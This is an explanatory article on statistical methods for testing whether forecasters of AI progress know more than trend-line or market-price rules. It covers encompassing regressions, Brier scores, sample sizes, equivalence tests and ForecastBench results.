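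The correlation r ignores the size of the departures. If Group B had multiplied all its departures by ten, its forecasts would have been dreadful, but r would still be 1. A poor baseline can also produce a high correlation for a group that gives the same forecast every time. Suppose the trend line predicts one doubling on three questions and three doublings on the other three, and the actual gain is always two doublings. A group that forecasts two doublings on every question departs from the trend by +1 and −1 exactly as the outcomes do, so its r is 1 and it also beats its own shifted trend line. The group was right to ignore the differences between the trend lines, but a simple base-rate rule could have done so too.

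### The encompassing regression

One forecast encompasses another when the other adds no useful information to it. Fair and Shiller (1990), in *Comparing Information in Forecasts from Econometric Models*, tested for this by regressing the actual values on both forecasts at once. For AI questions, the regression would be:

actual change = a + b × trend's forecast + c × group's forecast + error

The regression finds the constant a and the weights b and c that best fit the outcomes. If c is zero, the group's forecast adds nothing to the trend line. If b is zero and c is positive, the group's forecast already includes any useful information in the trend line. When both are positive, each forecast contains useful information the other lacks, and a mixture would forecast better than either. If both are zero, neither forecast is any more useful than the average outcome.

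For Group B, the regression gives a = 0.5, b = 0 and c = 1, whatever the trend line's forecasts were, as long as they varied. The constant corrects B's forecasts, and the trend line adds nothing to them. For Group A, the regression has no unique solution, because A's forecast is the trend plus a constant and different weights on the two forecasts can give the same fit. A's forecasts therefore add no information beyond the trend line and a constant.

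The constant makes the separation possible, because it absorbs the lean. Yock Chong and David Hendry's 1986 version of the test, as The Economics Network's *Forecast encompassing tests as a means of forecast comparison* sets it out, has no constant. It asks whether one forecast can explain the other's errors:

trend's error = λ × group's forecast + error

Suppose the trend line predicts two doublings on all six questions, so that Group A predicts 2.6. The trend line was too low on average, and any positive number will partly explain errors that are mostly positive. Here λ is 0.23, with a p-value of about 0.03, so A appears to add significant information. But the trend line's own forecast of 2 would pass the same test with the same p-value, even though a forecast cannot add information to itself. Fair and Shiller (1988), in *The Informational Content of Ex Ante Forecasts*, pointed out more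 generally that without a constant, even forecasts that are pure noise can get non-zero weights.

There is also an intermediate version, which keeps the constant but forces b and c to add up to one. It amounts to regressing the outcomes' departures on the group's departures:

o = a + c × g + error

Leaving out the constant means there is one less number to estimate, which helps when there are few questions, and c is easy to interpret. A c of 1 means the group's departures were the right size, 0.5 means they were twice as large as they should have been, and 2 means they were half as large as they should have been. But the group that forecast two doublings every time would also get a c of 1. In the full regression, its forecasts would become part of the constant, and it would get no credit for them.

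*Forecast Encompassing Tests and Probability Forecasts* (Clements and Harvey, 2006) compared the three versions in more detail. The versions agreed when the forecasts came from statistical models that used their information efficiently, but could disagree otherwise. Human forecasters seldom use information efficiently, so the full regression is the safer choice for them.

Fair and Shiller's 1988 study is a useful precedent because it compared forecasts people had made with mechanical ones. It used forecasts of US output growth from about 1976 to 1986 by a survey of economists and by two companies, Data Resources and Wharton, which adjusted their models by judgement. One mechanical rival extrapolated 17 components of output separately and added them up. It got a weight of about a third against either company, but the companies' forecasts kept significant weights of their own, so judgement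 had added something. The companies did worse against a much larger model that Fair had built. Their weights for forecasts four quarters ahead fell to about a third and were no longer statistically significant. Whether a group passes this test can therefore depend on how strong the mechanical rule is.

The two companies' forecasts were so alike that the regression couldn't show which was more informative. The same problem will arise in AI forecasting whenever a group stays close to the trend line, as the experts and superforecasters on the 2026 panel did with the slowest trend. The weights will then be so uncertain that an insignificant c will mean little.

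A forecast can get a negative weight because the forecast it is paired with adjusted too little to new data. The companies' forecasts one quarter ahead got negative weights when paired with the survey, whose respondents had answered later in the quarter. Fair and Shiller explain this with an example. Let X₁ be the best forecast from the older data and X₂ the adjustment that new data call for. If only a third of the survey's respondents use the new data, the survey's average is X₁ + X₂/3. The best combination is then three times the survey's average minus twice the older forecast, or X₁ + X₂. Something similar could happen with the 2026 panel, because some members probably answered before METR published its figure of 8 May. A weight above 1 on the panel and below 0 on a trend line from the older data would suggest that the panel moved in the right direction but not far enough.

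### Probability forecasts

Paired differences work for probabilities too, with Brier scores in place of squared distances. *Evaluating probability forecasts* (2012) treats each event as having a true but unknown probability and measures forecasts by their average loss against it. Nobody observes that probability, but the outcomes can be used instead when comparing two forecasters by Brier score. Suppose the true chance is 30%, and one forecaster says 40% and another 60%. Their squared errors against 30% are 0.01 and 0.09, a difference of 0.08. Against the outcome, the better forecaster wins by 0.20 if the event doesn't happen and loses by 0.20 if it does, which averages 0.7 × 0.20 − 0.3 × 0.20 = 0.08. The method is right on average, but the worse forecaster wins 30% of the time in this example, so comparing probabilities can take many questions.

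The choice of threshold can also decide the winner. Suppose each forecast from the trend line, Group A and Group B in the six-question example is the centre of a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.8 doublings. The organiser could ask for the probability that each outcome will at least reach the trend line, or the probability that it will finish at least half a doubling above it. All six outcomes reach the lower threshold and three reach the higher one. The table gives the average squared error of the probabilities.

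| Forecast | Threshold at the trend line | Threshold half a doubling higher |
|---|---|---|
| Trend line | 0.250 | 0.305 |
| Group A | 0.051 | 0.252 |
| Group B | 0.248 | 0.143 |

With the lower threshold every answer is yes, so A easily beats B by leaning towards fast progress, and B gains almost nothing from its ability to rank the questions. With the higher threshold the answers are mixed and B wins. An organiser should therefore ask for probabilities at several thresholds on each question, or for a whole distribution.

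The shifted rule works best on the log-odds scale, where a shift of 1 turns 50% into 73% and 5% into about 12%. For the encompassing regression, *At-Risk Transformation for U.S. Recession Prediction* (2026) offers a model to copy. It takes the log-odds of each competing forecast and estimates how much each one helps to predict whether a recession occurred. In its case, the benchmark forecasts added nothing once the regression included the new ones. The AI version would be:

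log-odds of the event = a + b × log-odds of the rule's forecast + c × log-odds of the group's forecast

The recession paper uses a probit curve instead of this logistic one, but the two have nearly the same shape. The constant again absorbs a uniform lean. Forecasts of 0% and 100% have infinite log-odds, so the scorer needs to cap forecasts, for example at 1% and 99%, and should choose the caps in advance. Small samples can also leave the regression with no finite answer. At the higher threshold in the table, B gave each of the three events that happened a higher probability than any of the three that didn't, so the regression can always improve its fit by raising c further.

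Clements and Harvey also tried the logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily than the Brier score. The condition for one forecast to encompass another was the same under both scores, so with enough questions the choice of score shouldn't change the conclusion.

### Group medians and individuals

A group's median forecast can be more accurate than a rule that beats nearly all of the group's members. Suppose each member of Group B gives the group's forecast plus a random error with a standard deviation of 0.6 doublings. A typical member's expected squared error is 0.25 + 0.36 = 0.61, which is worse than the trend line's 0.547. The median of 30 such members has an expected squared error of about 0.27.

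Someone deciding whether to rely on a single adviser needs the individual result, while someone deciding whether to pay for a panel needs the median. In the XPT, individuals did worse than both algorithms and the median did about as well as they did, so mixing the two results would have misled both people.

The size of a group also affects its error. The median forecast of seven members of Group B would have an expected error of about 0.33, compared with 0.27 for thirty members, though neither set knows more. On some of the XPT's questions, superforecasters far outnumbered AI specialists. A fair comparison would repeatedly draw equal numbers from each group and average the results.

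### How many questions are enough?

To have an 80% chance of detecting a true average difference d with a two-sided 5% test, a paired comparison needs roughly:

n = 7.85 × (s/d)²

The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 and 0.84 are values from the bell curve. If s and d in the six-question example were the true values, detecting A's advantage over the trend line would take 7.85 × (0.568/0.36)², or about 20 questions. Detecting A's much smaller advantage over B would take about 41.

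*The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous forum post (Dominus, 2026), compared the entries on ForecastBench with a rule that copies the prediction-market price. On 57 market questions, the superforecasters' median had a Brier score 0.0173 better than the price, with a 95% interval from 0.0016 to 0.0354. Dominus got the interval by redrawing the questions at random 2,000 times and recalculating the average. Its width implies an s of about 0.065, so by the formula the test needs around 110 questions. With 57, a true advantage of that size would have had only about an even chance of being detected.

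Testing many forecasters at once makes this harder, because some can look good by luck. Dominus tested 527 entries, nearly all of them AI systems, and 442 were significantly worse than the price after a correction for the number of tests. Only two, the superforecasters and an AI system called Cassi, seemed better before the correction, and neither did afterwards. Luck alone would produce about that many. Other people had singled out both before the analysis, so the evidence for them is a bit stronger than for a winner picked from the whole list.

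For the correlation between departures, the required number depends on how strong the true correlation is.

| True correlation | Questions needed |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 85 |
| 0.5 | about 29 |
| 0.7 | about 14 |

The XPT's 38 resolved questions would reliably detect only a correlation of about 0.44 or more, if they were independent.

They probably weren't. Epoch AI's analysis of the 2025 survey notes that scores on its five benchmarks are quite correlated, perhaps because they all reflect one underlying capability. If questions come in clusters of m, and the score differences within a cluster have an average correlation of ρ, then:

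effective number of questions = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

With clusters of five and a correlation of 0.5, the divisor is 3, so the comparison between A and B would need about 123 questions instead of 41. If all the questions belong to one cluster, because a single burst of progress lifts everything in the same year, the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ. A thousand such questions with a correlation of 0.5 would count for about two. (The 0.5 is invented, and Epoch AI was describing correlated scores, which don't necessarily produce equally correlated differences between forecasters.)

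Shared movement is much less of a problem for tests of whether a group can tell questions apart. If every outcome in the table had been a doubling higher, A's lead over the trend line would have been much larger, but the correlation between B's departures and the outcomes would still be 1. A single year with many varied questions can therefore provide some evidence about insight into individual questions. Testing whether a group's lean reflects knowledge requires many separate periods, because each period provides roughly one observation.

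### A study design

A study of AI forecasters could combine these tests as follows.

1. Write about 150 questions that resolve in 6 to 24 months, the range that Sarma and colleagues recommend for AI tournaments. Spread them over at least 30 clusters and several starting dates. Include quantities other than benchmark scores, some of which could easily disappoint an optimist.
2. Before anyone forecasts, freeze the data and publish the code for each rule: no change, a trend line with a long window, another with a short one, a base rate and always-predict-fast.
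3. Give every participant the same data and the trend lines' forecasts. There is a precedent in *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change*, in which the Forecasting Collaborative gave 86 teams historical trends before they registered monthly forecasts for a year. Seeing the baseline doesn't guarantee matching it, since ForecastBench's own AI models scored worse than the market price even when they had it in front of them.
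4. Have the same people answer every question, including AI specialists, specialists in other fields, superforecasters and members of the public. Ask each for a median, a 10th and a 90th percentile, and probabilities at three thresholds.
5. Register one main test in advance, such as whether the AI specialists' median gets a positive weight beside the long-window trend line in the full regression with a constant. Label everything else exploratory.
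6. Use the questions that resolve in the first year to estimate each group's shift. Apply that shift, unchanged, to the questions that resolve later.
7. On the later questions, report the paired difference from each rule, the gain from leaning, the gain from telling questions apart, the correlation between departures and the regression weights. Do this separately for group medians, using equal numbers of people, and for individuals.
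8. Calculate every interval by redrawing whole clusters of questions, so that a hundred people who answer one question don't count as a hundred outcomes. Then repeat the analysis with the short-window trend line, and publish the individual forecasts so that others can try rules of their own.

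## If a rule matches the winning group, did the group know nothing?

If the study just described finds that the shifted trend line forecasts as accurately as the AI specialists, nobody needs to assume that the specialists had insight, because a group without any could have won in the same way. They may still have had some, since equally accurate forecasts can come from insight or from a simple rule.

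Bayes' rule puts numbers on this. Compare two explanations for a win: either the group had insight, or it only leaned towards fast progress in a period when progress was fast. Suppose both seem equally likely beforehand, a group with insight would win 80% of the time, and a group with only the lean would win 90% of the time in such a period. After a win:

probability of insight = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.47

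The win moves the probability from 50% to 47%, so it is almost worthless as evidence.

The 90% comes from scoring the rule. Without that score, an observer might have guessed that a lean alone would win only 30% of the time, and the win would then have raised the probability of insight to 73%. The rule's success cancels that increase and leaves the probability only slightly below where it started. Even if the lean had been certain to win, the probability would have fallen only to 44%.

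Lowering the 47% much further takes evidence from individual questions. Suppose the scorer also tests whether the group's departures from the trend line correlate with the outcomes' departures. Suppose too that groups with insight pass this test 60% of the time and groups without it pass 5% of the time. A pass would raise the 47% to 91%, and a failure would lower it to 27%. These numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes a group has either insight or a lean, although it can have both.

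### Trusting the trend

Choosing to trust a trend may itself take knowledge. In 2022 there were plausible reasons to expect AI progress to slow, and a group that weighed them and stayed with the trend made a judgement that the rule didn't make. In *Golden Rule of Forecasting*, Armstrong, Green and Graefe (2015) say that part of what a forecaster should know is which methods work in which situations. They advise predicting less change when a series is unstable, when the trend runs against the causes at work, or when the forecast extends further ahead than the data go back.

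One method they describe uses 99 rules to weight each extrapolation, based on features of the series and what experts know about it. In a large forecasting competition, the method's typical error six years ahead was 42% lower than that of a simple average of the extrapolations. Knowing which trends to trust can therefore make forecasts more accurate.

However, that result came from many different series. A group that decides once that AI trends will continue and applies that decision to 40 benchmarks has made only one judgement, however many questions it wins. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) uses the 2024 US presidential election as an example. A forecaster could have assumed in September that one candidate would win and answered every question about 2025 politics accordingly. If the guess was right, the forecaster would have beaten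 more honest rivals on many questions.

The same can happen with AI. Suppose 40 questions each ask whether a score will finish above the trend line. If the field speeds up, 90% of the scores will, and if it slows down, 10% will. Both outcomes are equally likely. The table gives the average squared error of two forecasters who know nothing else.

| Forecast on every question | Field speeds up | Field slows down | Expected error |
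|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 90% | 0.09 | 0.73 | 0.41 |

The second forecaster is worse on average but wins half the time, and the figures would be the same with 4,000 questions. Some people do this on purpose. Paleka and colleagues quote the winner of a 2022 forecasting contest, who admitted choosing answers to maximise the chance of winning instead of the accuracy of each one. They recommend scoring forecasters over several separate periods, each with a new forecast date, so that no single event can decide the result. A group that guesses at random whether each period will be fast or slow has only a 1 in 16 chance of being right four times in a row.

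A single judgement can still be correct for good reasons, and it may be the most important one anyone had to make. The best way to tell is to read the group's written reasons. A group that explained in advance why the trend would hold, and what would change its mind, deserves more credit than one that only gave high numbers.

### Rules chosen after the outcome

A critic who already knows the outcomes can nearly always find a rule that did as well as the winners. Three windows, two scales, two starting points (the latest record or the fitted line) and two versions of a task suite make 24 trend lines. If each had an independent 10% chance of matching the group by luck, the chance of at least one match would be 92%. Real trend lines overlap, so the true chance would be lower, but still far above 10%.

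Whether a group seems to have known more than a trend rule can depend on the years used to fit the trend. For the 2026 panel's question about METR's 80% time horizon, which started from 1.5 hours, the trend since 2019 gave 3.7 hours for the end of the year and the trend since 2023 gave 5.8. If a group had correctly forecast 6 hours, a critic could cite the trend since 2023 to argue that it had only read a chart, while an admirer could cite the trend since 2019 to argue that it had shown foresight.

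The choice of scale can also change the date a straight line predicts. The Forecasting Research Institute has used straight lines to predict when AI systems would match superforecasters on ForecastBench. In March 2026 it replaced the Brier score with the Brier Index, which gives 100 to perfect forecasts and 50 to someone who always answers 50%. The institute's *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* reports that this moved the predicted date from March to May 2027, only because a line that is straight on one scale is curved on the other. In July 2026 the institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. If that claim is right, both lines predicted parity too late, although their 95% intervals included a date that early.

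One question can change the result. Leaving out the question on public concern about technology raises the 2025 survey's average skill score from about −8 to 0.81.

Registering the rule before anyone forecasts, as in the study design, solves much of this problem, because the rule then has only one chance at a lucky match. If the scorer registers five rules, readers can allow for five chances. But a registered rule can still be too easy to beat. An organiser who wants the forecasters to look clever could register a no-change rule for scores that everybody expects to rise. Letting critics register their own rules would help prevent this.

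Rules can't be registered in advance for questions that have already resolved, so the next best option is to run all 24 trend lines and report how many matched the winners. If 20 did, the win looks ordinary. If only two did, a critic who presents one of them as the obvious baseline probably found it by searching for a match.

### No difference found

Failing to find a significant difference between a group and a rule doesn't show that they are equally good. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) compared ten professional forecasters with the ten best AI forecasting bots on Metaculus. The professionals finished 0.26 points per question ahead, but the difference was far from significant (p = 0.935). Wilson concluded only that the sample was too weak to confirm a lead for the professionals.

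The Institute's July announcement described several AI systems as "statistically indistinguishable" from superforecasters. The p-value for Cassi, the top system, was 0.41, which can't establish that it equals the superforecasters, and the Institute warned that many of the confidence intervals overlapped substantially. Astral Codex Ten was less careful in November, when its *The AI Forecasting Agenda* cited ForecastBench as an example of AI forecasters that "equal or beat" the best humans. That claim has other support, since Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that an AI system won the Metaculus Cup in September.

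An equivalence test can show that the group and the rule perform about equally well. The scorer first sets a margin, which is the largest difference that would be too small to matter. The scorer then runs two tests, one for whether the group could be better than the rule by more than the margin and one for whether it could be worse by more than the margin. If the scorer can reject both possibilities at the 5% level, the two are equivalent for practical purposes. This is the same as checking that the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies inside the margin.

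Suppose a group's Brier score is 0.001 better than a rule's, the margin is 0.01, and the differences on individual questions have a standard deviation of 0.065, about the same as for the superforecasters and the market price on ForecastBench.

| Questions | 90% interval for the group's lead | Equivalent? |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −0.010 to 0.012 | Not shown |
| 400 | −0.004 to 0.006 | Yes |

An ordinary test would find no significant difference in either case, but only the larger sample justifies saying that the group and the rule are about equally accurate. If they really are equal, the number of independent questions needed for an 80% chance of showing it is roughly:

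n = 8.57 × (s / margin)²

Here, s is the standard deviation of the differences. The formula gives about 360 questions for a margin of 0.01 and about 1,450 for a margin of 0.005.

A wide margin makes equivalence too easy to show. In ForecastBench's first round, Karger and colleagues reported that on market questions the superforecasters' median had a Brier score of 0.074 and the public's had 0.089. With a margin of 0.015, a gap as large as the one between superforecasters and the public would count as unimportant.

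The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* claimed "overall performance parity" between superforecasters and experts on 38 questions. An equivalence test on so few questions would be reliable only with a margin of nearly half the standard deviation of the differences between the groups, even if the questions were independent. The same limit applies to the finding that the tournament's median forecast didn't beat the trend algorithm.

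Early claims of parity can also fail as more questions resolve. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* reports that four Google DeepMind systems ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary leaderboard in March 2026, but three had fallen below them by April. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the result, but anyone can check the rankings.

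### When forecasters already use the rule

Forecasters may match a rule because they used it. A forecaster might plot a trend, look hard for reasons to depart from it, find none, and submit the trend's number. This is useful work, but it gets the same score as submitting the number without thinking.

Half of ForecastBench's questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and the AI systems on its main leaderboard can see the market's price from about ten days before their forecasts are due. The natural baseline is a rule that copies this price. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger found in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 nearly followed this rule. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw and matched them exactly on 26 of 122 questions. Under the benchmark's original rules, a system could leave a market question blank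 and receive the crowd's latest forecast as its answer.

The Institute ran its own models on the same questions with and without the price. Dominus, whose forum analysis the previous section described, calculated that the models' median Brier Index was 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. The models owed nearly all of their success to the price, but copying it exactly would have scored higher, at 70.9.

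The superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi 76.6. The superforecasters could also see the market price, and one wrote that the market's 36% seemed about right. This was a considered judgement, but it earned the same score on that question as copying the price.

Dominus' main finding is that none of 527 entries beat the price after a correction for the number of tests. This doesn't contradict the Institute's announcement, because the Institute compared AI systems with superforecasters, while Dominus compared every entry with the price. An AI system can match the superforecasters even if neither has demonstrably beaten the market.

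A mismatch between prices weakens Dominus' conclusion. Dominus describes the entries as losing to the price they were shown, but the tests used the price on the day the forecasts were due, ten days later. On 3,175 questions with both prices, the newer one had a Brier score of 0.077 and the older one 0.084. An entry that copied the older price would have lost by about 0.008 on average, and some of the 442 entries that did significantly worse than the market may have lost by no more than that. The newer price is still a reasonable standard for systems that can look it up online.

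The correction for 527 tests is also too strict for Cassi and the superforecasters, since other people had already singled them out. Correcting for only two tests doubles their p-values from 0.004 and 0.017 to 0.008 and 0.034, both below the usual 0.05. This smaller correction is fair for the superforecasters, whom researchers recruited in 2024 for their earlier record. It is less fair for Cassi, which the Institute singled out for scoring well, probably on many of the same questions. So there is moderate evidence that the superforecasters knew something the market didn't, and weaker evidence that Cassi did.

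Two sets of forecasts can also score equally while containing different information. Suppose two events both happen. The market gave them 80% and 40%, and a forecaster gave them 40% and 80%. Each has an average squared error of 0.20. Averaging their forecasts gives 60% for both events, and the error falls to 0.16. If the forecaster had copied the market, the error would have stayed at 0.20.

Vaticinus Research (2026), in *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price*, ran a more formal version of this check on 25 rounds of ForecastBench, measuring how much better the price predicted outcomes when combined with another forecast. Adding a superforecaster's forecast raised the probability assigned to the actual outcome by about 9% in relative terms, for example from 50% to roughly 55%. Adding a leading AI model's forecast raised it by about 0.1%, and newer models helped no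 more than older ones. These results suggest that the models' rising scores mostly reflected better use of the price, but the paper is an unreviewed preprint from a developer of forecasting systems, and its human figure comes from 23 superforecasters in a single round.

Trading profits are a more direct test, because a trader who only agrees with the price has no reason to expect a profit. Hindustan Times reports that the forecasting company FutureSearch had gained 6% since June on a $100,000 portfolio, and that a developer at another company, Preseen, had turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months. The second gain could still be luck. A trader making fair bets can have up to about a 1 in 55,000 chance of multiplying their money that much, and the developer was not a randomly chosen trader, since this was the sixth-best return in the exchange's history. FutureSearch's smaller gain might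 be better evidence if it continues.

In studies of AI progress, trend lines serve the same role as the market price. A group that scores the same as the trend line may have no information of its own, or it may have used the line and added information that random errors hid. The final score can't distinguish these two cases, but the regressions and combinations in the previous section can help.

### Calling a change of slope

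Correctly forecasting a change of slope is the strongest evidence of a group's insight, because a trend-line rule can't predict one. An example would be a forecast in early 2024 that Epoch AI's index was about to start rising nearly twice as fast.

One correct call isn't enough, though, because always-predict-fast also gets every acceleration right. Denrell and Fang (2010) argued in *Predicting the Next Big Thing* that correctly predicting an extreme event can even be a sign of poor judgement. Extreme events are rare, so people who weigh all the evidence seldom predict them. People who go by intuition predict them often, so they may supply most of the successful predictions when one occurs. According to Warwick Business School's *Those experts heralded for beating the odds were just lucky*, Denrell and Fang found this pattern in three years of interest-rate and inflation forecasts from the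 *Wall Street Journal*, where the experts who had been right against the consensus were the worst forecasters in the long run.

An invented example shows how to tell the two types apart. Among 100 forecasters, 50 are careful and 50 like bold predictions. The careful ones predict a break in 30% of the years when one is coming and in 2% of other years. The bold ones predict a break in 40% of all years, whatever the evidence. When a break comes, 15 careful forecasters and 20 bold ones have predicted it, so only 43% of the successful forecasters are careful. Removing everyone who also raised a false alarm in any of three years without a break leaves about 14 careful forecasters and 4 bold ones, which raises the careful share to 77%.

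A correct call is more impressive if the forecaster gave a date and a size for the change and had raised few false alarms before. It is more impressive still if the forecaster has also correctly predicted a slowdown, because a forecaster who always leans the same way couldn't get both right.

Forecasters can also show insight by correctly predicting no change when everyone else expects one. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* gives an example from 2023. After Silicon Valley Bank collapsed, futures traders swung towards expecting no more interest-rate rises, while the superforecasters hardly changed their forecasts and were right. It is a good example, but the company chose it to defend its own forecasters, and a full list of such episodes would be more convincing.

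### When a lean is worth following

People who have to act on forecasts of AI can't always wait for several periods of data. If a group's accuracy comes only from its disposition, a rule with the same lean is cheaper than a panel, and anyone can inspect its assumptions. The group is more useful where no rule is available, as with a capability that nobody has measured yet. Its lean may still help there if the question belongs to the field where the lean has worked, but the XPT's forecasts of hydrogen costs are a reason not to rely on it in other fields.

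Whether to follow the group then depends on how likely fast progress is to continue. As in the earlier example, a group that gives every fast outcome 80% has a squared error of 0.04 if all the outcomes are fast and 0.64 if none are, compared with 0.25 for always saying 50%. If those are the only two possibilities and p is the probability of the first, following the group is better when:

0.04p + 0.64(1 − p) < 0.25

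This is true when p is above 65%. For a milder group that always says 60%, the threshold is 55%. The estimate of p should come from evidence such as investment and the supply of computer chips, because the group's past success can't show how long the fast period will last.

Costs may matter more than accuracy. Suppose a safety measure costs $1 million and would prevent $20 million of damage if an AI system reached a certain capability by a certain date. The measure is worth paying for if the probability is above 5%. If one group says 40% and another says 10%, both forecasts lead to the same decision, so there is no need to settle which group has insight. But forecasts can also fall on opposite sides of 5%. In 2022, the XPT's experts put the chance of an AI winning an Olympiad gold medal by July 2025 at 8.6%, and the superforecasters put it at 2.3%. If the measure had depended on that event,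 the experts' forecast would have led to the right decision, whether it came from knowledge or from a lean.

Anyone who follows a group because it tends to predict fast progress should decide in advance when to stop, for example after two six-month periods in which most outcomes fall below the group's forecasts. A group that always leans this way will keep predicting fast progress after progress has slowed.
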